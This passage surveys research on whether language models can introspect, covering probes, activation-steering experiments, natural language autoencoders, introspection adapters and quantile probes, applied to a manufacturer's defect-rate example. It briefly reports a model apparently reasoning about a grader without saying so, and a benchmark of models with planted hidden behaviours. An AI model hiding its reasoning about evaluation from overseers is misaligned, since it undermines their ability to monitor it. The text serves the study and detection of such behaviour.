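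A probe, or the model itself, can sometimes predict an internal quantity from the prompt alone. Singh and colleagues re-examined experiments in which models had predicted labels calculated from their own activations, apparently by introspection. Simple classifiers given only the representations of the input words, before the model had processed them in context, did about as well as the models. A probe for the defect-rate prior should therefore have to beat a similar classifier given only the manufacturer's question.

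### Does reporting a change count as introspection?

Researchers can also alter a model's activations and ask the model about the change. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave nine sentences to the open model OLMo 3 32B, altered its activations on one of them, and asked it which one. Early in training, a linear probe identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 11.1% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. In the finished base model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model's answers 89.6%.

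So a model can contain information that it doesn't report and later learn to report it, much as with the planted preferences. But the same probe was right 37.2% of the time on an untrained network with random weights, compared with 11.3% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. Part of the signal comes from how such networks pass a disturbance from layer to layer, not from anything the model has learned. Small changes to the set-up also made a large difference. The finished model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when the researchers altered layer 6 instead of the first layer.

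Researchers disagree about what a correct answer proves. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) found that separate components influenced whether a model reported a change and which position it named. When the components that influenced reporting were switched off, supplying the position didn't restore the report. The paper interprets this as a functional form of metacognition, in which a model processes information about its own state and regulates whether to express it.

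Singh and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a report counts as introspection only if it depends on information that isn't available from the prompt and comes from a representation of the model's own internal state, rather than merely being affected by that state. To test whether models recognise tampering with their activations or just notice that something is odd, they added a condition in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a topic but its activations were left alone. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported this as tampering too. They also failed to distinguish altered prompts from altered activations when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as an answer.

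By contrast, *Me, Myself, and π* found that leading models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, without special training. In one task, models had to predict which side of an ethical dilemma they would choose after reasoning at length. Asking Qwen3-32B for this prediction made it spread its attention more widely over the prompt at one layer, which accounted for 23.9% of the resulting shift in its answer. This internal difference is real, but it could also just mean that the model considered the dilemma more carefully. The comparison with other models is also weaker than Binder and colleagues', because those models had no training on the behaviour they were predicting.

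It matters to the manufacturer whether models can detect only anomalies, because an ordinary assumption about velter rings wouldn't stand out from the model's normal processing, so the model might never report it. He doesn't need to settle what counts as introspection.

### Descriptions in words and quantiles

Developers already use tools that translate a model's activations into text. One such tool, a *natural language autoencoder*, has two parts, one that describes a set of activations in words and one that tries to reconstruct the activations from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that researchers used this method during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 and found cases where the model appeared to be reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's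 output mentioned grading. A questionnaire about defect rates would not reveal this hidden assumption about the task's purpose.

The usual objection is that the describing model may base its descriptions on the surrounding text instead of the activations, which *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls *text inversion*. One way to check is to give the same prompt to several copies of a model, each trained to hint at a different secret word. If the descriptions differ between copies, the text can't be the reason.

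Another approach is to train the model to describe itself. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) presents add-ons that make models report behaviours they have learned. In a benchmark of models with known hidden behaviours, an AI investigator identified more of these behaviours with the adapters than with any alternative tested. The investigator had ten guesses per model, and one correct guess counted as success.

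These tools might reveal that a model expects few defects, but that description doesn't specify a probability distribution. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* comes closest to reading a distribution from a model's internals. It trained probes on Llama 2 7B to predict seven quantiles, from 2.5% to 97.5%, of the next number the model would write in a series. The intervals were less reliable on real series than on artificial ones. The 90% intervals contained 88.5% of the model's own answers when the probe had trained on the same datasets, 82.1% on datasets it hadn't seen, and 67.7% when it had trained only on artificial series.

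The labels for these probes came from sampling the model 100 times per series, so the probes save effort but can't reveal anything that sampling would miss. They also predict a number the model is about to write after seeing data, rather than its prior on a defect rate. The drop in coverage suggests that a probe trained on familiar parts may not work well on velter rings.

### What an outsider can do

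All of these methods need a model's weights or activations. A manufacturer who uses a commercial model over the internet has neither, and must rely on the developer or on evaluators to whom the developer has given access. The manufacturer could study an open model instead, but the findings might not apply to the commercial one, and probes generally need retraining for each model. Most of the detailed evidence comes from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and the best evidence about models' reports concerns planted preferences, defined by five simple weights.

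No published method seems able to read a model's full prior on an unfamiliar task from its activations. The proposed experiment with 100 invented parts would be a good place to try, because the known prior for each part would provide the labels that are otherwise missing. Researchers could train a quantile probe on 80 of the parts and test it on the other 20, including velter rings. If it worked, they could alter the activations it relied on to raise its reading from 10% to 20%. If the model's stated median and its estimates from inspection results both rose, both would depend on those activations. If only the stated median rose, the probe would have found the prior the model states for velter rings, not the one it uses to interpret inspection results.
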